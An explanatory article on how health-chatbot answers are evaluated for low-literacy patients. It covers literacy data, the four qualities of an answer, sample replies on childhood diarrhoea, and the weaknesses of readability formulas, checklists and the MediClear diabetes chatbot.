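# Evaluating chatbot health advice for low-literacy patients: accuracy, readability, register and spelling

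## What a correct answer must do for a patient who reads poorly

A health chatbot is a program that answers medical questions in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Around the start of 2025, 17% of adults in Germany were using AI applications to look for health information (Schaeffer, Griese and colleagues, 2025, in *Health Literacy in Times of Societal Uncertainty*).

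Researchers evaluate a model's health advice by asking it a set of questions and scoring the answers, usually for content. An exam question has one right option, and a doctor can compare a free-text answer with a reference answer that experts have written or approved. Researchers tend to treat wording as style, to be fixed later or scored separately. This is reasonable if patients can read whatever the model writes, but a large share of them can't.

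### Low literacy and low health literacy

Low literacy is limited ability to read and use written text, including being unable to read at all. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, measures it by giving reading tasks to adults aged 16 to 65. *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that an average of 26% scored at or below Level 1, ranging from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. Adults at Level 1 (17%) can manage a single page of up to a few hundred words if little on it distracts them. Those below Level 1 (9%) understand text one sentence at a time and can find a word or number in a very short passage. A typical chatbot answer, with headings and caveats, is near the limit of what the first group can read and beyond what the second can read.

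UNESCO, the UN's education agency, uses a lower literacy threshold and counts people worldwide. By its count, 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. UNDP's *The words that change lives* still opened with the same figure in September 2026.

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information, and a good reader may have little of it. The Netherlands shows the gap well. Fransen, Meulman and colleagues (2026), in *Gezondheidsvaardigheden in Nederland*, asked 11,441 people how easy or hard they found 47 tasks, such as judging the pros and cons of a treatment. Overall, 52.8% had difficulty. Yet only 19% of Dutch adults have low literacy or low numeracy, by the country table in OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*.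 Even if every one of those adults also belonged to the 52.8%, about a third of the population would read and count adequately and still struggle with health information. (The comparison is rough. The OECD tests people, while the Dutch survey asked them to rate themselves, and the age ranges differ.)

Estimates of low health literacy vary a lot with the questionnaire. Schaeffer and colleagues interviewed 2,648 German adults with a 47-question survey and put 55.7% of them in the low range. Jordan and Löbl (2026), in *Generic health literacy of adults in Germany*, used a 12-question version on 26,817 adults and got about 81%. American articles mostly cite 36%, from a 2003 national assessment. That assessment rated another 53% of adults intermediate and 12% proficient, according to Michigan State University's *National measures of health literacy*. None of these figures can safely be used to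 estimate how many of a chatbot's users will struggle.

In the German survey, 44.9% of respondents had low health literacy in understanding information, and 72.6% had low health literacy in appraising it. Plain wording helps patients understand an answer but does little to help them judge it. A patient who understands every word may still be unable to tell that the answer is wrong, so simplifying the language makes errors more dangerous, if anything.

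### Slow readers, readers of one script, and listeners

Patients with low literacy need quite different things from an answer. Some read correctly but slowly. The OECD timed adults with low skills as they judged whether single sentences made sense. About a quarter were "effortful readers", who made fewer than two mistakes but took 5.5 seconds or more per sentence (*Do countries face different low-skill challenges?*). Another quarter were slow and made more mistakes. Every extra sentence takes an effortful reader time and effort, so she may well stop before she reaches the warnings, which often come at the end.

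Other patients read well, but only in one language or script. The OECD survey has a short "doorstep" interview for people who cannot complete the main questionnaire because of a language barrier, and it estimates their scores from their background. Nearly all of these estimates are at the bottom of the scale. In this group, 91% were born abroad and 31% hold a post-secondary qualification, so an engineer who reads only Arabic can count as a low-literacy adult in Denmark, and simpler Danish will not help him much. Similarly, a woman who learned to read Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script, may be unable to read Hindi typed in Latin letters.

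People who cannot read at all need to hear the answer. NCES's *Health Literacy of America's Adults* reports that in the 2003 American assessment, adults with low health literacy were less likely than others to get health information from written sources and more likely to get a lot of it from radio and television. Spelling doesn't affect a listener unless it makes the voice software mispronounce a word, but she has to remember the dose because she cannot look back at it.

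### Four dimensions of an answer

An answer is semantically accurate if its medical content is true, complete enough to act on safely, and undistorted, whatever its wording. Simplifying an answer can make it less accurate. Will, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models*, had three chatbots from mid-2024 rewrite 60 online leaflets for a fifth-grade reader. The models were a GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced. Two of Claude's rewrites were easier to read but changed the medical content. One leaflet described breast growths that are sometimes painful, and Claude wrote that they "won't hurt you". Another advised stroke patients to practise bathroom transfers with their therapist first, and Claude replaced the therapist with "your helper", which could lead to a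 patient falling.

Readability is how easily the intended reader can read and understand a text. Readability formulas only estimate it, using features such as sentence and word length. When accurate advice is too hard to read, the patient either doesn't use it or acts on only the part they understood.

Register is the variety of a language suited to a situation, such as clinical, formal or everyday speech, and is easy to confuse with readability. Before their survey, Fransen and colleagues tested the questions on three women from a Dutch organisation run by and for people with low literacy, then replaced *vaccinaties* with *inentingen*. Both words mean "vaccinations" and have four syllables, so a formula that counts syllables would rate them the same, but *inentingen* is the everyday word. A patient who does not know the official word for a symptom will not recognise the symptom when her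 child has it.

Orthographic consistency means writing each word the same way throughout, with the same script, spelling and accents, and following the standard spelling where one exists. Fluent readers barely notice a variant spelling, but a slow reader who recognises words mostly by how they look may think two spellings of a medicine's name refer to two different medicines, and then give both or look for one that does not exist.

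### One question and four answers

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot what to do for her eighteen-month-old, who has had watery diarrhoea since yesterday. Current guidance settles most of what the answer should say. WHO's *Guideline on management of pneumonia and diarrhoea in children* (2024) recommends low-osmolarity oral rehydration solution (more dilute than the original formula) for watery diarrhoea with dehydration. It also recommends zinc, and advises against antibiotics unless there is blood in the stool. According to WHO's fact sheet *Diarrhoeal disease* (2024), the child should keep eating and breastfeeding.

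She also needs to know when home treatment is no longer enough. In the home-treatment plan from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2026), the reasons to take the child to a health worker are many watery stools, repeated vomiting, marked thirst, poor eating or drinking, fever, blood in the stool, and no improvement in three days. The WHO documents add sunken eyes, lethargy and convulsions. MSF puts its list last among the rules for home care, where a tired reader is least likely to reach it.

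Evaluators can easily misjudge the zinc dose for diarrhoea because the recommendation has changed. In 2004 a joint statement by WHO and UNICEF set it at 20 mg a day for 10 to 14 days, or 10 mg for infants under six months. WHO's 2024 guideline suggests 5 mg, based on evidence it rates as low-certainty. WHO said it made the change because the lower dose caused less vomiting and worked no worse against diarrhoea. A grader using an older reference answer would mark the current dose as a mistake. A model may also have learned the old dose from the twenty years of documents published before the change.

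Here are four possible replies, none of them from a real chatbot. Answer A is accurate but dense:

> An 18-month-old with acute watery diarrhoea can be treated at home with low-osmolarity oral rehydration solution (ORS), 5 mg of zinc once a day for 10–14 days, and continued feeding, including breastfeeding. The ORS should be mixed with the amount of clean water stated on the packet and given in small amounts after each loose stool. Antibiotics should not be given. A health worker should see the child right away if the child passes stools very often, has blood in the stool, has a fever, keeps vomiting, is very thirsty, eats or drinks poorly, has sunken eyes, is unusually tired and weak, has fits, or still has diarrhoea after three days.

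Answer B is easy, and omits the danger signs:

> Your child is losing water. Get a packet of ORS. Mix it with clean water. The packet shows how much water to use. Give small sips after each runny poo. Give 5 mg of zinc once a day for 10 to 14 days. Keep giving breast milk and food. Do not give antibiotics.

Answer C is accurate and short, in the register of a government notice:

> The caregiver must give the child ORS after each stool, following the instructions on the packet. The child also needs 5 mg of zinc a day for 10 to 14 days, and must keep feeding, including breastfeeding. Antibiotics are not needed. The caregiver must take the child to a health facility if the child passes stools often, has blood in the stool, has a fever, keeps vomiting, is very thirsty, or eats or drinks less than usual. The child must also go if they have sunken eyes, are unusually sleepy, have fits, or are not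 better within three days.

Answer D is accurate and plain, but gives the rehydration salts three names:

> Give your child ORS after each runny poo, in small sips. To make ORS, mix one packet with clean water. The packet shows how much water to use. Give 5 mg of zinc once a day for 10 to 14 days. Keep giving breast milk and food. Do not give antibiotics. Go to a health worker straight away if your child has a lot of runny poo, blood in the poo, a fever or a fit. Also go if your child keeps vomiting, is very thirsty, eats or drinks badly, has sunken eyes or is very sleepy. If your child is not better in three days, go even if the ORS seems to help.

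A, C and D contain the same medical content, and B omits one piece of it. All four require the mother to read the amount of water off a packet, so all four assume some numeracy. D's fault is common, though it may look trivial in English. WHO's own fact sheet uses "ORS" for both the solution and the salts in it, and a mother who confuses the two could give the powder undiluted. In a language without settled spelling, writing a single word three ways can cause the same confusion.

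### Is accessibility part of correctness?

Plain-language standards are based on what readers can do with a text. Under ISO 24495-1, the international standard published in 2023, readers should get what they need, find it easily, understand it easily and use it easily. The standard encourages writers to test a document with its readers, but it sets no school grade level. The US National Institutes of Health set a maximum of sixth grade for patient materials, as Will and colleagues note. Neither rule covers medical accuracy, so a leaflet could satisfy both and still recommend the wrong drug.

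On one view, accessibility is part of correctness. The best reason is that health advice is meant to be acted on. If the mother cannot understand the danger signs in answer A, she is no better off than with answer B, which omits them. Either way, the child stays at home with a fever, so it seems odd to call one answer correct and the other unsafe. The definition of semantic accuracy gives this view some support, since whether an answer is "complete enough to act on safely" may depend on who is acting.

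Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, built a system on something close to this view. Their NoteAid-Chatbot, a small model based on Llama 3.2, explains hospital discharge notes in conversation. In the final stage of training, its reward depended on how well a simulated patient, the language model GPT-4o-mini, then answered comprehension questions about the note. This is the method's weak point, because GPT-4o-mini could answer correctly from wording that a reader at Level 1 would not understand.

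The rival view is that accessibility should be reported separately from correctness. The best argument for it is that accessibility depends on the reader but accuracy does not. Answer A may suit a nurse perfectly well, and its zinc dose is right for both the nurse and the mother. An evaluator who marks the whole answer incorrect hides the fact that the dose is right and gives no clue about what to fix. Merging the two qualities could also let easy wording make up for a missing danger sign, depending on how the scores are combined.

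Will and colleagues measured readability and accuracy separately, with readability as the main outcome and accuracy as a check on it. ChatGPT, which simplified least, had no recorded errors, while Gemini and Claude had two each. Four errors in 180 rewrites are too few to establish a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, but a combined score would have hidden the possibility. Separate scores do not guarantee that either quality is measured well. The rewrites averaged 200 to 250 words, down from averages of 400 to 950 in the originals, and the reviewers looked for changed or misrepresented meaning. They might have passed a leaflet that left out its warning signs, as answer B does.

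The two camps disagree about whether "correct" describes the text or what happens when a particular person uses it. Evidence can still inform this dispute. If patients who receive accurate but difficult answers make the same dangerous choices as patients who receive false ones, it becomes hard to defend calling an answer "correct" without considering the reader. If the same answer regularly works for some patients and fails for others, any single verdict will mislead somebody, which strengthens the case for separate reporting.

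## Reading-grade formulas applied to chatbot answers

Studies that score readability separately usually run the answer through a readability formula, most often one that gives a school grade. *Quantifying Readability in Chatbot-Generated Medical Texts Using Classical Linguistic Indices* (2026) reviewed 140 studies that applied such formulas to chatbots' medical answers. The studies used 14 different formulas, including the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which was used 117 times. Most of the answers scored above eighth grade, the review's upper limit for patient materials.

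Software can apply a reading-grade formula in a second. Because no patient has to take part, a grade can be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

### Counting words, sentences and syllables

Studies of chatbot health answers mostly use three readability formulas. Flesch Reading Ease uses average sentence length and average syllables per word to give a score, normally between 0 and 100, with higher scores for easier text. Flesch-Kincaid converts the same two measurements into a US school grade. SMOG, the Simple Measure of Gobbledygook, also gives a grade, but bases it on the number of words with three or more syllables ("long words" below).

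- Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)
- Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59
- SMOG grade = 3.1291 + 1.0430 × √(30 × long words ÷ sentences)

On the Flesch scale, a text scoring 90 or more suits an average fifth-grader and one scoring under 30 suits university graduates, according to *Evaluation of Quality and Readability of Health Information Websites*.

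Take some advice for the mother whose child has watery diarrhoea:

> Do not give your child antibiotics. Keep giving breast milk and food. Go to the clinic if you see blood in the poo.

This advice has 23 words, 3 sentences and 29 syllables, so it averages 7.67 words per sentence and 1.26 syllables per word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 2.99 + 14.88 − 15.59 = 2.28, which is easy enough for a second-grader. Deleting "not" makes the advice wrong, but the text then has 22 words and 28 syllables, and its grade is 2.29. The SMOG grade stays at 6.43 because it depends only on the number of sentences and the number of words with three or more syllables.

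Reading-grade formulas were not designed to check meaning. Weiss (2007) points out in *Health literacy and patient safety*, an American Medical Association manual for doctors, that Flesch-Kincaid gives a grade even to rows of x's. A study that reports only grades would therefore rate two versions of the same advice as equally good if their grades matched, even if their meanings differed.

The example also gets a 2 from one formula and a 6 from the other, partly because the formulas were calibrated differently. According to *Multiple Automated Health Literacy Assessments of Written Health Information*, a SMOG grade of 8 means that an eighth-grader should answer every multiple-choice question about the text correctly. Flesch Reading Ease is calibrated to 75% correct, and Flesch-Kincaid to only 35% on a test in which the reader fills in missing words. A sixth-grade score from Flesch-Kincaid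 therefore indicates much less comprehension than the same score from SMOG.

A single word can also change the SMOG grade of a short answer considerably. SMOG's inventor meant it for samples of 30 sentences, and the formula scales up the count of long words in shorter texts, so each long word in a three-sentence answer counts as ten. Changing "clinic" to "hospital" in the advice above would raise its SMOG grade from 6.4 to 7.8, though hardly any parent would find it harder to read.

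### Heart failure: one formula, two calculators

Even a single formula can give contradictory results. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026) collected 432 answers by putting 108 English questions about heart failure to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Copilot. They used the versions online between 1 and 5 August 2025. They put each question to each chatbot once, in a fresh session, and asked for a concise answer that patients could easily understand.

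They chose SMOG in advance as their main measure of readability and ran every answer through two free online calculators. Readability Formulas was the primary one, and Online Utility was there to check that the results held up. These are the average SMOG grades:

| Questions | Calculator | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Perplexity | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge (50) | Readability Formulas | 8.24 | 8.53 | 11.98 | 8.48 |
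| | Online Utility | 15.31 | 11.75 | 15.07 | 16.18 |
| Management (41) | Readability Formulas | 9.02 | 8.73 | 10.22 | 9.48 |
| | Online Utility | 12.96 | 11.61 | 11.14 | 14.20 |
| Other (17) | Readability Formulas | 8.29 | 7.96 | 9.23 | 8.89 |
| | Online Utility | 11.62 | 11.69 | 11.07 | 14.09 |

ChatGPT's answers to the basic-knowledge questions were the easiest to read by the first calculator but nearly the hardest by the second, which scored them seven grades higher. Perplexity's answers to the management questions (on drugs, diet and self-care) were the hardest by the first calculator and the easiest by the second. Both calculators do show that readability varies between chatbots, as Qin and colleagues conclude, but they rank the chatbots too differently to help a clinic decide which one to recommend.

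Their explanation is that the two sites may follow different rules for splitting text into words and sentences, counting syllables and rounding. SMOG uses only the number of long words and the number of sentences, and the sentence count seems the more likely cause of the gap. Chatbots often answer in bulleted lists, which help readers but can distort this count. The Government of Canada's *Readability formulas, programs and tools* explains that formulas measure a sentence from one full stop to the next, so a list without full stops counts as one long sentence. Suppose an answer has 20 long words. If the software finds 20 sentences, the SMOG grade is 8.8, but if it runs the list items together and finds only 5, the grade is 14.6. This difference of 5.8 grades is about the size of the gap between the two calculators for ChatGPT. The spread of ChatGPT's scores on basic knowledge also tripled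 on the second calculator, as one would expect if the software miscounted sentences in some answers and not in others.

Earlier work had given good reason to distrust both sites. Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas*, ran ten US government health pages through eight calculators and also calculated the grades by hand. For the same text and formula, results differed by up to 12.9 grades. The largest gap was for a page on diabetes risk factors, which one program put at grade 7 and Online Utility at 19.9. After the researchers removed incomplete sentences and stray full stops, all six programs that used that formula put the page between grades 10 and 11. However, this cleaning deleted more than a fifth of the text from half of the pages.

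Mac and colleagues excluded the SMOG grades from a calculator they call "Readability Formula" because it applied the SMOG formula incorrectly. Qin and colleagues later appear to have used the same site as their primary calculator. Its owners may have corrected it by 2025, but all its grades in the table are low. Online Utility's grades agreed poorly with the hand calculations.

Qin and colleagues also had two reviewers check all 432 answers against the American heart failure guideline and other evidence. The reviewers found a clinically meaningful claim that was wrong, unsupported or misleading in 40 answers: 6 from DeepSeek, 8 from ChatGPT, 10 from Copilot and 16 from Perplexity. They rated none of these as highly dangerous. Perplexity was therefore the least accurate chatbot. Its answers were also the hardest to read according to the first calculator, but the easiest to read on management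 questions according to the second. The second result would be more worrying, because easy wording makes errors more dangerous.

### Thunderstorm asthma: one set of answers, five grades

Changing the formula causes similar trouble. Thunderstorms can break up pollen and set off asthma attacks in many people at once, including people who have never had asthma. Zhu, Feng and Cao (2026), in *The information challenge in public health crises*, asked four chatbots about this, using 24 popular search phrases, and scored the answers with six formulas. Five of the six give a grade. For ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, the median grades were:

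| Formula | Median grade | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| SMOG | 9.89 | long words, sentences |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 10.37 | syllables, sentence length |
| Gunning Fog | 11.65 | long words, sentence length |
| Automated Readability Index | 12.78 | letters, sentence length |
| Coleman-Liau | 13.85 | letters, sentence length |

Depending on the formula, the same answers were graded as suitable for readers ranging from a fifteen-year-old to a university student. A hospital that allowed nothing above grade 10 would accept ChatGPT's answers only if it used SMOG. All five formulas placed the answers well above sixth grade, which makes that finding more reliable than any single grade.

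Zhu and colleagues reported lower grades from SMOG than from Flesch-Kincaid, which is odd. SMOG has the strictest calibration, so it should normally give higher grades, and it did on all ten pages that Mac and colleagues scored by hand. Zhu and colleagues used a single online calculator, which may have miscalculated SMOG.

### Where the sixth-grade target comes from

The usual pass mark in these studies, sixth grade, is based on the average reading levels of American adults. Weiss recommends writing at a fifth- or sixth-grade level so that most adults can read the text, and at a third- to fifth-grade level for practices with many patients at risk of low literacy. He writes that the average American adult reads at about an eighth-grade level, and the average person on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, at a fifth-grade level. By these figures, a sixth-grade leaflet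 is too hard for the average Medicaid patient. The target is also not evidence that patients act more safely on a sixth-grade text than on an eighth-grade one.

In one example of reaching the target, the manual replaces a 274-word handout on strep throat, written at tenth-grade level, with 43 words at sixth-grade level. The short version is far better at telling patients what to do: take the pills twice a day for ten days, even after you feel well, or risk serious heart problems. However, it no longer mentions that the pills are penicillin or that people allergic to penicillin can take something else. A careful doctor will already have asked about allergies, but a chatbot may not have.

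The target is almost unreachable for some topics. One example is primary aldosteronism, in which the adrenal glands make too much of the hormone aldosterone, causing high blood pressure. For *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues put 17 questions about it to four chatbots on 27 July 2026: ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the versions of Copilot and Perplexity then available to free accounts. The answers' median Flesch-Kincaid grades ran from 13.3 to 15.3, and their median Coleman-Liau grades from 17.2 to 19.9. These models were much newer than the GPT-4o in the asthma study, and their answers had higher reading grades.

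The topic explains some of this. Most of the questions contained the word "hyperaldosteronism", which has eight syllables. Each time it replaces a one-syllable word in a 100-word answer, the Flesch-Kincaid grade rises by about 0.8. Five mentions add about four grades, even if the answer explains the word well, and a patient who will hear it from her doctor needs to learn it. Chen and colleagues did not score any human-written leaflets on the disease for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the way the chatbots wrote. *Tips for getting an accurate reading level score* advises writers to remove medical terms before calculating the score. This is sensible if the answer explains its terms, but otherwise the score leaves out words that patients may not understand.

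The rankings also changed from formula to formula here, even though one program did all the scoring. ChatGPT's answers were the easiest of the four by SMOG and the hardest by Flesch Reading Ease. Gemini's were the hardest by Flesch-Kincaid but the second easiest by Flesch Reading Ease. Those two formulas use the same measurements, but relative to sentence length, Flesch Reading Ease gives word length nearly three times as much weight as Flesch-Kincaid does. Neither weighting is right for every patient, and a chatbot that writes short sentences full of long words will seem harder to read by Flesch Reading Ease than by Flesch-Kincaid.

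### What patients thought of a voice chatbot

Formulas could still be useful if their scores tracked what patients experience. Maywald, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Readability of Chatbot Responses in Prostate Cancer and Urological Care*. Patients at a urology clinic in Mannheim, Germany, talked to a voice chatbot running GPT-4 just before seeing their doctor. They could ask whatever they liked, and they read the answers on a tablet while listening to them. The researchers had not instructed the chatbot to use simple language. Afterwards, patients rated four statements about how clear the information was, from 1 to 5.

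The study covers 231 conversations, in which the chatbot wrote an average of 175 words in about 15 sentences. Its language scored as difficult on all three German formulas. The average on the German version of Flesch Reading Ease was 43, while patient materials should score at least 70. But of the patients who answered, 90.5% agreed that they had understood the technical information well, 87.9% that they had understood the content, 82.7% that the chatbot had put things clearly, and 70.6% that it had explained things well.

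Formula scores did not correlate notably with patients' ratings. The three formulas agreed closely with one another, with correlations as strong as 0.92. Formulas built from the same inputs will agree whether or not they measure what readers understand, although the 2026 review of 140 studies counts such agreement as a reason to trust them.

The patients' clarity ratings do not show that the patients were right and the formulas wrong. Maywald and colleagues did not test what patients retained, because everyone asked about something different and they could not set one knowledge test for all. They also did not check the answers for medical accuracy. A patient could have misunderstood the chatbot, or correctly understood a false statement, and still have given it top marks for clarity. Weiss warns doctors against asking "Do you understand?", because patients often say yes when they have understood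 nothing, and recommends asking them to explain the instructions back.

Other features of the study could also explain the lack of correlation. Nearly all the answers were difficult and nearly all the ratings were high, so there was little variation to correlate. The formulas scored only a transcript, whereas the patients also heard a voice and could ask about anything they had missed. Few of the patients were among those who struggle most with reading. About 85% had already looked up medical information on the internet, and only 13% of those who gave their education were in the lowest category. Ratings did not differ by education, but with so few people in that category, the study could easily have missed a difference.

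Formulas do only a little better on written text outside a chatbot conversation. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability measures with people's judgments of plain-language summaries. Most of the measures, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlated poorly with the judgments. The best language model reached a higher correlation, 0.56, but that still leaves most of the variation unexplained. These judgments too were opinions about readability, and only a comprehension test, with questions or tasks based on the text, measures what a reader understood.

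### Why English formulas fail in other languages

The numbers in an English formula describe English. German words are longer on average, so an unadjusted formula makes ordinary German look like a legal contract. The version that Maywald and colleagues used, which dates from 1978, has different weights:

- German Flesch Reading Ease = 180 − (words per sentence) − 58.5 × (syllables per word)

Based on the study's averages, the chatbot's words had roughly 2.1 syllables each. The English formula would have scored the same answers at about 14 instead of 43 and classed them as reading for graduates.

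They also used LIX, a Swedish formula from 1968 that avoids syllables altogether:

- LIX = (words per sentence) + (percentage of words with more than six letters)

LIX counts letters, which is easier for software than counting syllables, and it works tolerably in several European languages. But it treats long words as difficult, which works badly for German. *Blutdruckmessgerät* has 18 letters, but it is just "blood pressure monitor" written as one word, and anyone who knows the parts can work out the meaning. Turkish and Finnish words also grow long because they use endings where English uses separate short words. Arabic normally leaves short vowels unwritten, so a program can't count the syllables in a word from its letters alone.

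Adapting a formula to a new language means collecting texts in that language, testing readers on them and fitting new weights. For many languages, nobody has done this. If an evaluator translates a chatbot's Hindi or Tetun answer into English and scores the translation, the score measures the readability of the translation, not of the original answer. None of these formulas accounts for register or spelling, so the reply in the last section that gave rehydration salts three different names would not score worse for doing so.

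### What the PEMAT checklist adds

Some researchers supplement formulas with a checklist. The best known is the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). According to AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?*, the version for printed materials has 17 items on whether people of varying health literacy can understand the key messages (understandability) and 7 on whether they can tell what to do (actionability). A rater marks each item, and each set produces a separate percentage.

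The PEMAT's items cover features that readability formulas don't measure. One is whether the text defines its medical terms, so an answer that explains "hyperaldosteronism" can pass. Another is whether it breaks an action into explicit steps. Answer A to the mother's question puts all its danger signs in one long sentence, so it would do worse here than answer D, but a writer could fix that. The PEMAT does not cover accuracy. AHRQ recommends using it with a readability formula and then testing the material with patients.

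Reading-grade formulas and the PEMAT can rate the same text very differently. *Large Language Models vs. Professional Resources for Post-Treatment Quality-of-Life Questions* (Alabdalhussein, Al-Khafaji and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to 14 questions from people recovering from head and neck cancer. The answers came from two cancer information websites and, in July 2025, from ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The websites averaged a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6.9, ChatGPT 9.0, Gemini 11.1 and Claude 12.0. All four scored between 82 and 85 on PEMAT understandability, with no significant difference, and got only about half the points on actionability.

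Perhaps good organisation made up for Claude's long words. It is at least as likely that the PEMAT checklist is too coarse to register a five-grade gap in reading level, or that the raters were poorly placed to notice it. AHRQ designed the PEMAT for professionals to fill in, and professionals are poor judges of plain language. For example, Zhu and colleagues criticise Perplexity for using terms like "airway spasm" in its asthma answers, but their suggested plain alternative, which begins "alleviating airway hyperresponsiveness through inhaled aerosolised medications", is harder to read.

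### What formulas are good for

The argument for formulas starts with the harm that unreadable instructions can do. *The Principles of Readability*, by DuBay, opens with child car seats, which cut the risk of a fatal injury by 71% when parents use them correctly. Studies found that 79 to 94% of seats were used improperly. Publishers and developers can't test every leaflet or chatbot answer on readers. A formula is free, gives the same result every time on the same software, and reliably flags an answer written at a fourteenth-grade level as a problem.

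Readability formulas work best for comparing two versions of the same text. *Online Plain Language Tool and Health Information Quality*, a randomised trial of software that helps health staff write plainly, used the SMOG grade as its main outcome. This is a reasonable choice, since a calculator that scores every text two grades too high still gives the correct difference between versions. This no longer holds when the error depends on layout, as it probably did with heart failure. If a chatbot turns a paragraph into bullet points, the new version may be easier to read but get a worse grade. Evaluators therefore need to convert lists into sentences, use one formula and one program throughout, name the program, and check that it works. *Improving readability of layperson abstracts and summaries in oncology*, published in 2026, reports SMOG scores from WebFX, another calculator whose SMOG scores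 Mac and colleagues had rejected in 2022 as wrongly computed.

A comparison of versions also has to keep the content the same, because a rewrite can get a lower reading grade just by leaving out the danger signs, as answer B does.

The formulas also have a modest use as a prompt for editing. AHRQ's *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports* suggests circling the long words and long sentences and asking whether readers will find them hard, then doing the same for short words that may be unfamiliar. The second step would catch "renin" (a kidney enzyme that comes up in aldosteronism), a two-syllable word that most people don't know.

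*Toolkit Part 7*, guidance for the US Medicare agency, warns that requiring text to meet a reading-grade level can do harm. Writers can meet the requirement by splitting sentences, which removes words like "because" and "unless" that tell a patient why or when an instruction applies. A chatbot required to write at a sixth-grade level can do the same.

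## A diabetes chatbot held to a sixth-grade reading level

MediClear is a chatbot that must answer questions about diabetes at or below a sixth-grade reading level. Kafle, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built it on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and describe it in *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*. They published most of its instructions, so we can see how the reading-level target affects the writing.

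### How MediClear produces an answer

Kafle and colleagues split documents from five sources, including WHO and Diabetes Australia, into overlapping passages of 1,000 characters. When a patient asks a question, the software runs two searches, one for the four passages that best match the question's words and one for the four closest to its meaning. It then gives these passages to the model and instructs it to use nothing else. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to keep the model from making things up.

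The instructions also list about 30 lay terms to use in place of clinical ones, such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction". Kafle and colleagues compiled the list by hand, choosing the long clinical terms that most often pushed answers over the target reading level. Most of the substitutions help, but a few change the meaning. "Glycated haemoglobin" becomes "blood sugar test". The glycated haemoglobin test reflects average blood sugar over two or three months, but the blood sugar test that patients know best is the finger-prick they do at home. The model must also write "stop" instead of "prevent", so "exercise can help prevent type 2 diabetes" becomes "exercise can help stop type 2 diabetes". Someone who already has the disease could take this as a promise of a cure.

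To write the answer, the model gets the Flesch-Kincaid formula itself, along with rules for satisfying it. Every sentence must have fewer than 14 words, words must average under 1.5 syllables, and the model may not join two ideas with "which", "although" or "however". (The limits are too loose for the target. A text right at both of them would score 7.6.)

A validator then calculates the answer's grade. It turns bullet points into sentences first, which avoids the miscounting that probably distorted the heart failure grades. If the grade is above 6, the validator checks whether long sentences or long words raised it and prompts the model to rewrite the whole answer, splitting any sentence of more than ten words. After three attempts, the patient gets the best version.

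The instructions forbid the model to add information, both at the start and when it rewrites. They don't require it to keep existing information, so a rewrite can omit a warning without breaking any rule.

### What Kafle and colleagues measured

They compared MediClear's answers with answers that the same model wrote from the same passages under a different prompt. These are the average Flesch-Kincaid grades:

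| Questions | Comparison prompt | MediClear | MediClear answers at grade 6 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (30) | 7.08 | 4.27 | 29 (96.7%) |
| Easy (10, all also in the general set) | 7.77 | 4.04 | 10 (100%) |
| Hard (10) | 11.79 | 5.01 | 10 (100%) |

The comparison favors MediClear, because the other prompt described the user as a professional and demanded a formal, academic tone, which nobody would ask of a chatbot for patients. A fairer comparison is with a model asked to write plainly. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, asked 25 models to answer 533 public health questions at a sixth-grade level and without jargon. GPT-4o-mini's average grades ranged from 3.9 to 5.1, depending on the type of question. The questions were different, but GPT-4o-mini achieved almost exactly MediClear's range without a lexicon, validator or rewriting.

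Ten people also tried MediClear and gave 49 sets of ratings, all for simplified answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, the answers averaged 4.76 for ease of understanding, 4.33 for satisfaction and 4.02 for trustworthiness. In 45 of the 49 sets, the rater said they would use the tool again. Five of the ten had a medical or healthcare background, and Kafle and colleagues report nothing else about the raters. They did not measure literacy, so there is no evidence that any rater had trouble reading.

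Some of these numbers are also inconsistent. The average ease rating was 4.78 among people without a medical background and 3.50 among those with one. For the overall average to be 4.76, only about one of the 49 ratings could have come from someone with a medical background, and a single rating can't be 3.50.

One of MediClear's design requirements was that it not hallucinate, but the study does not report comparing its answers with the retrieved passages. Each answer includes a line naming its source, but the model writes that line itself. The only evidence on accuracy is how much the raters trusted the answers.

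### When the target is also the measure of success

The software rejects answers above grade 6, and Kafle and colleagues then count how many answers are at or below grade 6. A success rate of 96.7 to 100% shows that the validator works, but it is weak evidence that patients can read the answers. The researchers also planned to use a second formula, SMOG, which would have been a partial check. Several answers had too few sentences for it, and they report no SMOG grades.

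A readability formula becomes less reliable when writers aim for a particular score. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) point out in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* that the formula's weights come from tests of 531 US Navy personnel on passages from training manuals. People wrote those passages, and people who write short sentences are usually also trying to be clear, whereas a program can shorten sentences without making them clearer. Tanprasert and Kauchak took the output of a text simplification program and put a full stop at a random place in every sentence, which lowered the average grade level from 5.02 to 1.42. Splitting one sentence in ten this way was enough to make the program score better than a rival it had previously trailed.

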